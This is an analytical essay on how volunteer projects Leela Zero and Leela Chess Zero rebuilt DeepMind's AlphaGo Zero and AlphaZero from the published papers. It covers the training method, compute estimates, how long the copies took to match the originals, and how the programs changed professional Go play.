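# Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero as evidence on how fast frontier AI results replicate

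## What did DeepMind publish, and what did the volunteers have to rebuild?

Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) are free, open-source programs that play Go and chess, respectively, better than any human. Volunteers built them from published descriptions of two programs by DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory. DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero in the journal *Nature* in October 2017 and AlphaZero in a preprint that December, but did not release the code or the trained networks for either. Because the volunteers had only the papers, their results are evidence on whether a leading developer can keep an AI capability exclusive while publishing how it works.

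In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player has roughly 250 moves to choose from, and the game has about 10^170 legal positions, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), so no computer can search them all. Hand-written formulas for scoring a position had worked in chess but failed in Go, where the value of a group of stones depends on the whole board. DeepMind's first AlphaGo instead used neural networks that learned partly from human experts' games, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero started with random play and learned only by playing itself, without human games, according to DeepMind's announcement (2017).

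### The training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a program built around a single neural network, a large mathematical function whose learned numbers, called weights, hold the program's skill. The network takes a board position and produces two outputs. The policy output, **p**, gives a probability to each of 362 possible moves (361 intersections, plus passing). The value output, *v*, is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player to move, with 1 meaning a certain win.

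Before each move in training, the program improves on these first impressions with a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The program runs the network once on that position, then carries the value back up the line and updates the average for every move along it. On the way down, the simulation always takes the move with the highest *Q* + *U*, where

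$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

This rule is called PUCT. *s* is a position and *a* is a move from it. *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the average value that earlier simulations found after that move, and *P*(*s*,*a*) is the probability that the policy output gave it. *N*(*s*,*a*) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and the sum under the square root is the number that have tried any move *b* from the same position. The constant *c*<sub>puct</sub> sets how strongly the search favours exploring over repeating moves that have scored well.

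Suppose, for example, that *c*<sub>puct</sub> is 1 and the search has tried moves from a position 100 times. Move A has probability 0.5, 60 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its *U* is 0.5 × 10 / 61, or about 0.08, and its total is 0.18. Move B has probability 0.1, 3 visits and an average value of 0, so its *U* is 0.1 × 10 / 4, or 0.25, and its total is also 0.25. The next simulation goes to B because its total is higher. If B keeps turning out badly, its visit count rises, its *U* shrinks and the search returns to A.

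At the end of the search, the share of visits each move received forms a new set of probabilities, **π**. These probabilities usually favor much stronger moves than **p** does. In the final version of AlphaGo Zero, the policy output alone was rated 3,055 Elo, and the same network with search was rated 5,185. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of games.

Training closes that gap from below. The program plays both sides of a game, choosing its moves from **π**, with some random noise so that it tries unusual ones. When the game ends, it stores every position together with its **π** and the final result *z*, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. It then adjusts the network's weights, *θ*, to reduce a single number, the loss:

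$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared gap between the predicted result and the real one. The second multiplies each move's search probability by the logarithm of its policy probability and sums over all moves; with the minus sign in front, it is smallest when **p** matches **π**. The last term is the sum of the squared weights times a small constant *c* (0.0001, and unrelated to *c*<sub>puct</sub>), which makes the network less likely to memorise its games. The network therefore learns to predict immediately what the search took 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from better predictions and finds better moves, and the cycle repeats.

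As a safeguard in this cycle, AlphaGo Zero tested the new network after every 1,000 training steps. The new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it as the source of self-play games only if it won more than 55% of them. The margin was meant to avoid promoting a network that had won by chance. DeepMind ran the procedure twice. The smaller run lasted three days and 4.9 million games, and its program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The larger run took 40 days and 29 million games.

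*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Its program, AlphaZero, used the same loss, except that *z* could also be 0, for a draw. It dropped the 55% test and instead updated one network continually, using the latest version to play the next games. It also used only 800 simulations a move. For chess, DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs, Google's own neural-network chips, to generate 44 million self-play games in nine hours. The trained program lost no games in a 100-game match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion.

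### What was in the papers

The *Nature* paper on Go gives almost enough detail to rebuild the system. It lists every layer of the network: an opening layer, then 19 or 39 identical blocks, each with two sets of 256 filters that scan the board through a 3 × 3 window, then a separate branch for each output. (DeepMind rounds these up and calls them the 20-block and 40-block networks.) It also gives the loss, the learning-rate schedule, the amount of random noise, and the size of the pool from which training positions are drawn, which is 500,000 recent games. The AlphaZero preprint adds the details specific to chess. The input is 119 layers of 8 × 8 numbers covering the last eight positions, castling rights, repetitions and the like, and the policy output covers 4,672 conceivable moves. The preprint refers readers to the Go paper for everything else.

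In *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, a case study of the volunteer projects, Tanksley and Wunsch (2019) wrongly state that DeepMind withheld the network architecture. Their conclusion that outsiders could construct a similar system "with some assumptions" is better supported.

The main things DeepMind left out were the code and the weights. Tian summarized this as "No code, No model" on a slide in *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, a talk about Facebook's own attempt. DeepMind did not release its self-play games either, and the data statement in the *Nature* paper names only two collections of human games, which were used for comparison.

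The smaller gaps were in the settings. The most obvious is *c*<sub>puct</sub>, which Silver and colleagues call "a constant" without giving its value. They tuned the search settings automatically, then tuned them again for the 40-day run, but listed neither set of results. AlphaZero reused one set for all three games, and the preprint does not list it either. Other passages were ambiguous. The team behind Minigo, another open reimplementation, had to work out whether the program kept its search tree from one move to the next during self-play or only in test matches. They also puzzled over the paper's starting value of zero for the *Q* of an untried move. Zero means an even game, so in a losing position every untried move looks better than the ones already examined, and the search spreads its visits over too many moves. They were also unsure whether the network should learn from the full distribution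 of visits or only from the most-visited move. This was ambiguous because AlphaGo Zero always played the most-visited move after the 30th move of a game. *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (2020) still found only limited guidance in DeepMind's papers on how to set some important parameters, and why.

Even so, the method did not look hard to copy. In an early message to computer-go, a mailing list for people who write Go programs, a contributor signing as GCP called the training procedure "not very complicated at all", but added that many things look fast when you have 64 graphics processors.

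### Pascutto, Linscott and the volunteers' machines

GCP was Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer. In the European Go Federation's interview *Gian-Carlo Pascutto* (2018), he recalled writing his first chess program, Sjeng, as a school project. Its commercial successor, Deep Sjeng, won two world championships. He then moved to Go and wrote Leela, which learned from strong human players' games and had a good deal of human Go knowledge programmed in. Leela Zero shares the name but has only the rules programmed in. Pascutto was a weak player who had last played Go almost 20 years before.

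Gary Linscott, who started the chess project, had if anything a more suitable background. Linscott's *Personal Projects* lists a chess program called GarboChess (2008), a Go app for Windows phones that used Monte Carlo tree search (2010), and Fishtest (2013). Fishtest distributes test games for Stockfish, which Linscott co-authored, to volunteers' computers. It had already solved, for testing, much of the organisational problem that copying AlphaZero would pose for training.

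Lc0 began as a modified copy, or fork, of Leela Zero's code. Leela Zero's README, the code's introductory page, describes Lc0's first version as the Stockfish engine ported to the Leela Zero framework. Lc0 also inherited some of Leela Zero's guesswork. In the forum thread *Announcing lczero* (2018), Linscott explained that the program still used Leela Zero's exploration setting, which was chosen for Go, and probably needed a different one for chess.

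Both projects split the training loop at the same point, giving self-play to volunteers because the games are independent and can easily be spread across many machines. A Leela Zero volunteer downloaded and ran a small program called autogtp, which connected to the project's server, played games in the background with the current network, and uploaded the results after each one. The training files have a simple format, with little beyond what the loss function needs: the position, whose turn it was, the 362 search probabilities and the winner. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* describes a similar process for chess, in which the volunteer's program fetched the latest network, played itself and sent back the games, and the server issued new weights once enough games had arrived.

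The chess server ran on fairly ordinary web technology. Linscott recalls one disaster, when storing the full text of every game overwhelmed the database. On one day in October 2018, 176 users contributed 973,932 games. At that rate, the volunteers would have needed about 45 days to match AlphaZero's 44 million games.

About 500 people connected to the Go project on a typical day, and never fewer than 200 at once, according to Shine's *Belgian reinvents Leela Zero and upsets Chinese professionals as go gets overhaul*. Pascutto had guessed that perhaps ten enthusiasts would join, based on the number of people who lent their computers to Stockfish.

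The README calls Leela Zero a "fairly faithful reimplementation" and points out one deliberate change to the network's input. AlphaGo Zero's network took 17 input planes, each a 19 × 19 grid of ones and zeros. Eight showed the current player's stones over the last eight positions, eight showed the opponent's, and the last was all ones if Black was to move and all zeros if White was. Networks of this type surround the board with a border of zeros so that their 3 × 3 windows can reach the edge points. With Black to move, the contrast between the plane of ones and the border marked the edge of the board. With White to move, the plane and the border were both zeros, so the network had a slightly harder time detecting the edge. Leela Zero replaces the last plane with two, one filled with ones when Black is to move and the other when White is, so the network can detect the edge equally well for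 either color.

### Where the 1,700 years came from

According to the README, the program could not play well without weights, and recomputing AlphaGo Zero's would take "about 1700 years on commodity hardware." Pascutto calculated that figure himself and posted it to the computer-go list in October 2017, two days after DeepMind's announcement. The copy of the README at ecosyste.ms links to his message.

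Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, had rebuilt the 40-block network and timed it on a GTX 1080 Ti, a high-end graphics card for home computers. The card took 93 seconds to evaluate 2,000 batches of eight positions. A single move needs 1,600 evaluations, or 200 batches, and so 9.3 seconds, against DeepMind's 0.4. He assumed 200 moves a game and took the 29 million games from the paper:

9.3 seconds × 200 moves × 29,000,000 games ≈ 54 billion seconds ≈ 1,700 years

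The arithmetic is right, but some of the inputs are less certain than others. The game count and the 1,600 simulations come from DeepMind, and the 9.3 seconds was measured. The 200 moves is a guess, since the paper gives no average game length, and 250 moves would push the total past 2,100 years. Pascutto left out the time for training the network because it could run alongside the games. That seems fair, because at the training speed he measured, the same card could have completed the 40-day run's training steps in a little over a year and a half. The 9.3 seconds may somewhat understate how fast home hardware could be, because DeepMind (2018) later rated its first-generation TPU as roughly similar in speed to a Titan V, a graphics card anyone could buy.

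Pascutto's first estimate had been seven years, because the paper mentions 64 graphics processors, and running 64 of them for 40 days is about seven years' work for one. But those processors only trained the network. DeepMind had also left out how many machines played the games, and Pascutto asked the list whether he had missed a factor of 100 somewhere, which he had not. At 0.4 seconds a move and 200 moves a game, DeepMind would have needed about 670 of its machines running in parallel to finish 29 million games in 40 days, and about 1,500 for the three-day run.

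Tian's much smaller estimate of 15.5 years on one graphics processor also circulated. It covers the three-day run's 4.9 million games, a sixth as many, and is exactly what you get if a game lasts 250 moves at 0.4 seconds each. That speed seems to be DeepMind's rather than a home computer's.

The 1,700-year estimate was for repeating DeepMind's largest run at full size on one card, which nobody on the list proposed doing. Within hours, another member had suggested starting with 20 blocks and 128 filters, which would cut the work about eightfold. Pascutto added that 400 simulations a move would probably be enough, making the total reduction 32-fold. A single machine would still need about 53 years, and the ten volunteers he was expecting would need about five. He was more hopeful, since a smaller network should also learn faster, and thought ten people could probably get some results in a few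 months.

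## How long did the copies take to match the originals?

The volunteers had running code about a week after DeepMind's Go paper and five weeks after its chess paper. Matching the original's playing strength probably took more than a year in chess, and nobody has measured this for Go. Each lag in the table starts from the date of the paper that introduced the original program (19 October 2017 for AlphaGo Zero and 5 December 2017 for AlphaZero).

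| Yardstick | Leela Zero (Go) | Lc0 (chess) |
|---|---|---|
| Working code | 25 October 2017: about a week | 9 January 2018: five weeks |
| Professional or grandmaster strength | By April 2018: about six months | By late April 2018: under five months |
| The original's strength | Never measured | Probably by May 2019: 17 months. Measured in 2024 |
| Visible effect on human players | Within months, though an older program may have started it | No clear starting point |

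### From running code to professional strength

Pascutto released only code in October 2017. The first trained network followed on 10 November, and volunteers began contributing games the same day. That network had one block and 8 filters, compared with 20 or 40 blocks and 256 filters in DeepMind's versions.

In early February 2018, the Chinese press reported that the program had been praised as close to professional strength. Pascutto saw good results about four months into the training, which would be March. In April, Shine reported that the program had beaten many professionals on the Chinese platform Yike Weiqi, including national champions, but still made "some very amateurish mistakes". The article gave no scores, so it is better evidence that the program could beat professionals than that it did so reliably.

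Lc0 took about as long to reach the equivalent level. Albert Silver, an editor at the chess site ChessBase, tested it in late April 2018 for *Leela Chess Zero: AlphaZero for the PC*. It solved 41 of 100 easy tactical puzzles, while Firefly, a weak program rated 2250, solved 94. Lc0 then beat Firefly 10–0 in games and drew a match 14½–14½ with Nebula, a program rated a little over 2700. Silver estimated Lc0's rating at about 2700 on a gaming laptop.

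Linscott told Silver that Lc0 had convincingly beaten international masters and grandmasters, the two highest titles in chess, in recent games. Those were blitz and bullet games, with only minutes per player, and humans do worst against computers when they have the least time. By then, Lc0 had played 8.2 million training games, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million, and its network was much smaller, with 10 blocks and 128 filters.

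### Against other programs

That same month Lc0 entered the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online league for chess programs, and came last in the lowest division. It lost 25 of its 28 games, drew two, and won one because its opponent crashed. Chess programs had been far better than grandmasters for years, so a program could beat grandmasters at fast chess and still lose badly to other programs. Linscott estimated Lc0's rating at 2600 to 2800 and Stockfish's at about 3300.

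Lc0 took another year to reach the top. In August 2018 it won the lowest division with 14 wins, 12 draws and 2 losses. In season 14, which ran into early 2019, it won three divisions in a row and came second in the top one. That put it in the 100-game final against Stockfish, which it lost 49.5–50.5. In April 2019 it became the first neural-network program to win Chess.com's computer championship. In May it beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 in the season 15 final, with 14 wins, 7 losses and 79 draws.

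Lc0 won the TCEC final once more, in season 17 in 2020. According to Leela Chess Zero's blog, the score was 52.5–47.5, and Lc0 still made tactical blunders and sometimes failed to convert winning positions. Later that year Stockfish added NNUE, a type of small neural network that runs fast on ordinary processors, and beat Lc0 54.5–45.5 in the season 19 final. Lc0 has not won a TCEC final since. It has usually finished second, but in 2026 it came third in season 29, and it placed fifth in the rapid event and ninth in the bullet event of Chess.com's championship. It is still far stronger than any human, but it is no longer clearly the second-best chess program.

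There is less tournament evidence for Leela Zero. It came third at a world computer Go tournament in Fuzhou, China, on 28 April 2018, behind two programs from the Chinese technology company Tencent. This placed a volunteer project among the best Go programs that entered public tournaments, six months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. The project kept training until its server closed on 15 February 2021. Its last network had 40 blocks and 256 filters, the same size as AlphaGo Zero's largest network.

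### Did Lc0 catch AlphaZero?

For years the only way to compare AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero was by their results against Stockfish. That comparison is unreliable because they played different versions of Stockfish under different conditions.

Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 in 2017 with 28 wins and 72 draws, a 64% score, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected that the version was a year old, had too little memory and had to spend exactly one minute on every move, which made its time management useless. DeepMind then ran a longer match with more memory and normal time limits, and published the results in *Science* in December 2018. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, a 57% score, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 points.

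Lc0's 53.5% score in May 2019 corresponds to a lead of only about 24 Elo points, but against a newer version of Stockfish. Lc0 had overtaken AlphaZero on both estimates of AlphaZero's lead if that version was more than about 75 points stronger than the one AlphaZero had beaten, and on neither if it was less than about 30 points stronger.

Stockfish 9 and 10 had both been released by then. When the *Science* paper appeared, Mark Lefler, a developer of the rival program Komodo, said Stockfish had already become much stronger. His colleague Larry Kaufman expected Stockfish 10 to beat AlphaZero under TCEC conditions. Lc0 beat Stockfish 10 or a later version, so it had probably caught up with AlphaZero by May 2019. It may have done so a few months earlier, when it lost the season 14 final by one point.

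This evidence supports only a "probably." Three or four decisive games either way in a 100-game match would change the assessment, and Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess, so small Elo differences can hide larger differences in skill. The hardware is also hard to compare, because AlphaZero played on four of Google's TPUs and Stockfish on ordinary processor cores, and there is no agreed way to equate their computing power.

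*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) included a direct test, although its main subject was how well a network can play chess without search. For comparison, the team ran a tournament of 11 programs, with 400 games between each pair. Ruoss and most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, so they could enter AlphaZero itself, trained on as many games as in the 2017 preprint.

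With 400 search simulations per move, Lc0 was rated 2858 and AlphaZero 2470, which implies that Lc0 would score about 90% against AlphaZero. Lc0 was also ahead without search, when each program chose moves from its network's policy output alone, with a rating of 2292 to AlphaZero's 1777.

This shows that Lc0 passed AlphaZero, but not when, because the Lc0 network in the test was years newer than the one that won in 2019. It was also much larger, with 15 blocks of 768 filters. If its blocks follow AlphaZero's design, they hold about 160 million weights, compared with 27.6 million in AlphaZero's whole network. Each of Lc0's 400 simulations would then take roughly six times as much computation, and Lc0's lead would be smaller if both programs had equal time instead of equal simulations.

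### Why nobody can date the match in Go

Leela Zero has no equivalent test, because it never played AlphaGo Zero and DeepMind never entered AlphaGo Zero in a public tournament. Pascutto called Leela Zero "for all intents and purposes" an open-source AlphaGo Zero, but he was referring to the method. He was more careful about its strength, which he described as "maybe close enough".

Games against humans can't show whether a copy has matched its original once both programs win nearly every game. A program 800 Elo points above the professionals would score 99% against them. One 1,500 points above them could score only slightly higher, even though it would easily beat the first program.

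The ratings that self-play projects compute during training tend to be too high. Suppose a project uses AlphaGo Zero's test, which promotes a new network if it scores 55% against the current one over 400 games. A 55% score is worth 35 Elo points. But luck commonly shifts the result by 2.5 percentage points, and a lucky network is more likely to pass. If the promoted networks would win 53% of games in the long run, each is only 21 points better than the last. After 100 promotions, the chart shows a rise of 3,500 points, but the true rise is 2,100. A new network may also have learned to exploit weaknesses specific to its predecessor, which raises its rating but doesn't help it against other opponents.

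Ratings also don't carry over from one group of opponents to another. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained was rated 2299 against other programs on the chess site Lichess and 2895 against humans there. Comparing a Leela Zero rating from the project's own chart with the 5185 that DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero therefore doesn't show whether Leela Zero had matched it. KataGo is a later and stronger open-source program, but even in its case, its creator said in 2020 only that it was likely stronger than AlphaGo Zero.

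### When did human players change?

A capability can also count as having spread when people start to use it. Go is good for studying this because archives record every move of most professional games, and a strong program can grade those moves afterwards. Chess has no clear starting point because players had trained with superhuman programs for years before AlphaZero.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used Leela Zero to grade 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, they compared the chance of winning after the professional's move with the chance after the move Leela Zero chose. If the chance was 49% after the professional's move and 52% after Leela Zero's, the gap was 3 percentage points. The average gap was 3.52 points.

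The gap barely changed after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. It fell markedly after Leela Zero's release in October 2017, with nearly all of the fall in each player's first 50 moves. Shin and colleagues think this is because AlphaGo had left players only a set of finished games, while Leela Zero let them set up any position and see the program's candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning with each, and the predicted continuation. Pascutto had made the same complaint about AlphaGo, saying that Go players "have gotten only a few games to study."

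As a check, the study compared players doing South Korea's compulsory military service with those who were not. Serving players had little access to Go programs or to computers that could run them, and they showed no sustained improvement, while the others did. The comparison is clever but has limited statistical power. Serving players could enter at most one tournament a month, so their averages are noisy and a modest improvement would be hard to detect. They also missed ordinary practice and study, so the lack of AI may not fully explain the difference.

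The starting date is also a weak point. On 25 October 2017 Leela Zero was code without a network, and no professional could have learned anything from it for months. It makes more sense to treat the date as the start of a period in which open-source programs became useful. Shin and colleagues say that similar programs and teaching tools followed.

Choi, Kang and colleagues, in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023, revised 2025), use a starting date eight months earlier, February 2017, when Pascutto updated his older program, Leela, with deep learning similar to that of the first AlphaGo. They also used Leela Zero to grade moves, 749,190 of them from 24,973 professional games played from 2015 to 2019, and concentrated on the first 30 moves of each game. Before the update, players' moves lowered their chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points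 compared with the program's best choice. Afterwards the average loss was 0.76 points smaller, a drop of about 30%. Players under 27 improved more than older ones, and Chinese and Korean players improved more than Japanese ones, who had taken less interest in AlphaGo.

Choi and colleagues seem to overstate the strength of the updated Leela, which they describe as far superior to the best professional. The Korean press called it professional-level when it came out, and *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, an essay by a former Go teacher, puts the version in use at the end of 2017 on par with the top European players, who are generally weaker than the leading Asian professionals. Such a program was not the superhuman instructor that the study assumes, though it could still teach professionals something, particularly about openings.

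The two studies' findings differ less than their dates suggest. When Choi and colleagues allowed for a trend over time, they estimated an improvement of 0.22 points in the first full quarter after Leela's update, growing by about 0.12 points each quarter. On those figures, roughly two-thirds of the improvement by the end of 2019 came after Leela Zero's release. Because the model assumes steady growth, it cannot show whether Leela Zero sped up the improvement. The older Leela probably started the improvement, and Leela Zero and its successors probably produced most of the rest. Testimony supports both parts of this explanation. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said he had used an AI program since 2017, and Choi and colleagues report that South Korea's national team trained with Leela Zero.

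*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) uses an earlier date, AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, and finds that professionals' decisions improved significantly afterwards. Comparing decisions before and after that date cannot separate the effect of watching AlphaGo from the effect of the free programs that came a year or two later.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures the style of professional play rather than its quality. It calculates how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This "tension" was steady until 2007, rose after 2008, when Go programs were still weaker than professionals, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. Some of the change therefore began before any version of AlphaGo existed, so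 the released programs cannot explain all of it.

What players learned also seems narrow. Shin and colleagues found no visible improvement between each player's 51st and 140th moves. *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* goes further, arguing that professionals have memorized the programs' openings and play no better than before once they leave them. The measured improvement may also be somewhat too large, because both large studies used Leela Zero to grade players who were learning from Leela Zero or its relatives. A player who copied its openings would score better even where another move was just as good. Still, the programs were strong enough that copying them probably did help.

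Professionals began to play measurably better openings between 11 and about 24 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The improvement followed the arrival of programs they could run themselves and came before anyone had matched AlphaGo Zero.

Even a weaker copy could help a player cheat. In early 2018 the referee of an online European team championship voided a player's results on suspicion of AI use in a game played when Leela Zero was about a month old. The accusers pointed to similarities with the older Leela. The player's team appealed and won, so the case shows only how early the suspicion arose. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) describes a firmer case, in which a 13-year-old professional confessed to using an AI program in an online tournament match in September 2020. The player's average gap to Leela Zero was 1.02 points in that match, compared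 with 2.35 in 51 other professional games.

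## What made the copying fast, and what slowed it?

A lack of computing power slowed the volunteers most. Facebook followed the same published method with 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) and trained a superhuman Go program in a little over a week. The full run took 16 days and would have taken Leela Zero's volunteers between ten months and two years. DeepMind's papers also left out some settings, which slowed the volunteers further, most visibly in chess. Since then, better methods and faster chips have made the same work far cheaper.

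### The published method

DeepMind's papers gave other programmers a procedure and proof that it worked, and many used them. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), the paper on Facebook's program, lists three other open-source projects that performed about as well as Leela Zero: Minigo, AQ and Tencent's PhoenixGo. It also lists five proprietary programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

Facebook already had much of what it needed before the AlphaGo Zero paper came out in October 2017. Its researchers had written a Go program, DarkForest, in 2015 and a platform for training game-playing programs, ELF, in 2017. Six months after the paper, they had a program that could beat top professionals. The timing suggests that they had been missing the paper's method, although Facebook may also have assigned more people and machines to Go once the method looked promising.

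Proof that the method worked mattered because a self-play program with a bug usually keeps running. The Facebook team once accidentally divided the policy part of the training signal by 362. The program still reached the level of a strong amateur, then almost stopped improving. A team that didn't know how far the method could go might have mistaken that plateau for the method's limit.

Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Eric Jang*) that being first always takes much more computing power than catching up, because the first team is trying to get a result at all and has little reason to economise. The first team also has no strong program to train against.

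### Facebook's GPUs and the volunteers' computers

Facebook's main run trained a network of 20 blocks and 256 filters from random play. It used 2,000 Nvidia V100 data-centre GPUs to play about 20 million games and another eight to train the network. According to the paper, the program was superhuman after nine days, and training ended after about 16.

2,000 GPUs × 16 days = 32,000 GPU-days ≈ 88 GPU-years

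The first nine days account for about 49 of those years. Tian and colleagues later thought half as many training steps might have given a similar result.

An earlier prototype of ELF OpenGo, which Facebook trained in April 2018 with 20 blocks and 224 filters, won the program's best-known victories. It played five games against each of four professionals from the world's top 30, including Shin Jin-seo, then ranked fifth, and won all 20. The program had 50 seconds a move, enough for about 80,000 simulations, and the professionals had no time limit. With 50 seconds a move for each side, it beat Leela Zero's network of 25 April 2018 by 980 games to 18, a gap of about 700 Elo points.

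The paper doesn't give the amount of computing used to train the prototype, and nobody can repeat that training because the team changed the code while it was running. The main run is a reasonable guide to the amount, though. It matched the prototype's strength about two-thirds of the way through, after roughly 58 GPU-years, and the network Facebook finally chose was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype.

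Leela Zero's volunteers had been training for five and a half months when their network lost that match. Nobody recorded which graphics cards they owned, so their computing power can only be compared roughly with Facebook's. One of Facebook's V100s played about one move a second with a 20-block network and 1,600 simulations. In the test behind the 1,700-year estimate, Pascutto's home card needed 9.3 seconds a move with a 40-block network, so it would have needed about 4.7 with 20 blocks. At that speed, Facebook's run would take one such card about 410 years. The 200 volunteers who were always connected would need two years, and 500 would need ten months. Many people had slower cards or lent them for only part of the day, so the run would probably have taken longer.

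Facebook then released its code, trained networks and 20 million games, so anyone who wanted a superhuman Go program could download one.

### Why home computers could help at all

Self-play is easy to divide because the games are independent and each takes a lot of computation. A 200-move game with 1,600 simulations a move takes about 320,000 runs of the network. Training is harder to divide because every step changes the same set of weights, so both Leela projects did it centrally. But training was a small part of the job, and in Facebook's run it used eight of the 2,008 GPUs.

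Slow computers were useful too. A game on Facebook's system took about an hour, while a new network appeared every 10 to 15 minutes, so several successive networks might play parts of the same game. The pool of training games typically included games from more than 25 networks. Tian and colleagues found that mixing networks within a game had only a mild effect. A volunteer's computer could therefore return a game some time after the server had moved on to a newer network, and the game would still be useful for training.

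The volunteers also saved work by starting with small networks. The computation needed to evaluate a position grows roughly with the number of blocks times the square of the number of filters. The Chessprogramming wiki lists four sizes that Lc0 used:

| Blocks | Filters | Computation per position, relative to the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 1 |
| 10 | 128 | 7 |
| 15 | 192 | 23 |
| 20 | 256 | 53 |

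The same volunteers could play about 53 times as many games with the smallest network as with the largest. A small network also shows progress sooner, but it levels off earlier, after which more games don't help. The project could then switch to a larger network and train it on the stored games, because their format doesn't depend on the size of the network that played them.

### What the missing settings cost

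Tian and colleagues list the settings they could not find in DeepMind's papers. Both papers omit the exploration constant, *c*<sub>puct</sub>, and the size of the "virtual loss". This is a temporary penalty that each thread puts on the moves it is examining, so that other threads searching the same position look elsewhere. The AlphaZero preprint also omits the size of the pool of training games.

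In Facebook's tests, no value for the virtual loss beat the obvious guess of 1, which means that each thread assumes one lost game. A value of 0.5 did about as well, winning 49% of games against the default of 1, but 0.1 won only 22% and 5 won only 30%. These tests took little compute because the team could use a network it had already trained.

Checking *c*<sub>puct</sub> took much more computation, since it affects which games the program learns from. Facebook tested values of 0.5, 1.5 and 5 in separate training runs, each about a third as long as the main one, and 1.5 was clearly the best. If the network was the same size as in the main run, each test would have taken almost 30 GPU-years, more than volunteers could devote to testing a single number.

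One of DeepMind's published changes, dropping AlphaGo Zero's 55% test for new networks, saved a great deal of time. Facebook began with the older procedure and found that switching to AlphaZero's let its system play more than five times as many games. It then trained two small networks of 5 blocks and 64 filters for 12 hours each, one with each procedure, and the AlphaZero-style network won 100 games to 0. Because machines on Facebook's cluster had to wait for one another under the older procedure, this result doesn't show that a network learns more from each game under the newer one.

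Lc0's developers had a harder time with *c*<sub>puct</sub>, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019). They decided that the value in an early training run, Test10, was too low. The next run, Test20, used 5.0, which "had never really worked", and they suspended the run in November 2018. Test30 kept 5.0 but added a technique called policy sharpening to counteract its effects. In Facebook's experiments with Go, 5 was one of the two values that did worse.

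On 6 December 2018 DeepMind published the full AlphaZero paper in *Science*, with pseudocode for the training procedure. Lc0's developers spent the next 11 days or so testing what it revealed:

- **Exploration.** They read AlphaZero's *c*<sub>puct</sub> as 2.4, about half their own value, and found more detail on the formula around it.
- **Randomness.** AlphaZero always chose its best move once each side had made 15 moves. Lc0 had kept choosing with some randomness throughout the game, and its developers blamed this for its poor endgames.
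- **Untried moves.** They understood AlphaZero to treat a move it had not yet examined as a loss. Lc0 estimated the move's value from the position before it.

Even the fuller paper left some details unclear. In the forum thread *Alphazero news*, crem, who worked on Lc0, noted that the text described random move choice during training without mentioning a cutoff, while the pseudocode seemed to have one. crem asked DeepMind's Matthew Lai which was right. The team's reading of how AlphaZero valued untried moves also changed. Leela Chess Zero's later *Alphazero Primer* gives the starting value as 0 and calls it a draw. The difference between the readings may come down to scale, since 0 is a draw if values run from −1 to 1 and a loss if they run from 0 to 1. Lc0 kept the approach it had inherited from Leela Zero.

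The developers concluded that AlphaZero's settings were good and policy sharpening was bad. The immediate gain in strength was small, and changing settings during a run had made the results hard to interpret. It also lost them computing power. Lc0 was still entering an old network in tournaments, its best network had not improved for almost six months, and volunteers were leaving. On 19 December the team stopped experimenting and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Lowering it is a normal stage of training that the experiments had delayed. The network improved at once and volunteers began to return.

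The larger benefit may have come later. The network that beat Stockfish in May 2019 came from Test40, a run that began after the *Science* paper and so could use the better settings from the start. But by then Lc0 had also added a new type of network layer and improved its search. Nobody has separated these effects, so the paper's contribution to that win is unknown.

### The programmers

Skilled labour is the hardest input to measure, because no one kept a record of the hours. The projects did document how much depended on a few specialists. A team around Alexander Lyashuk rewrote Lc0's engine for speed soon after the project began, and Ankan Banerjee wrote the code that runs its networks efficiently on Nvidia cards. Each such speedup let the same volunteers play more games.

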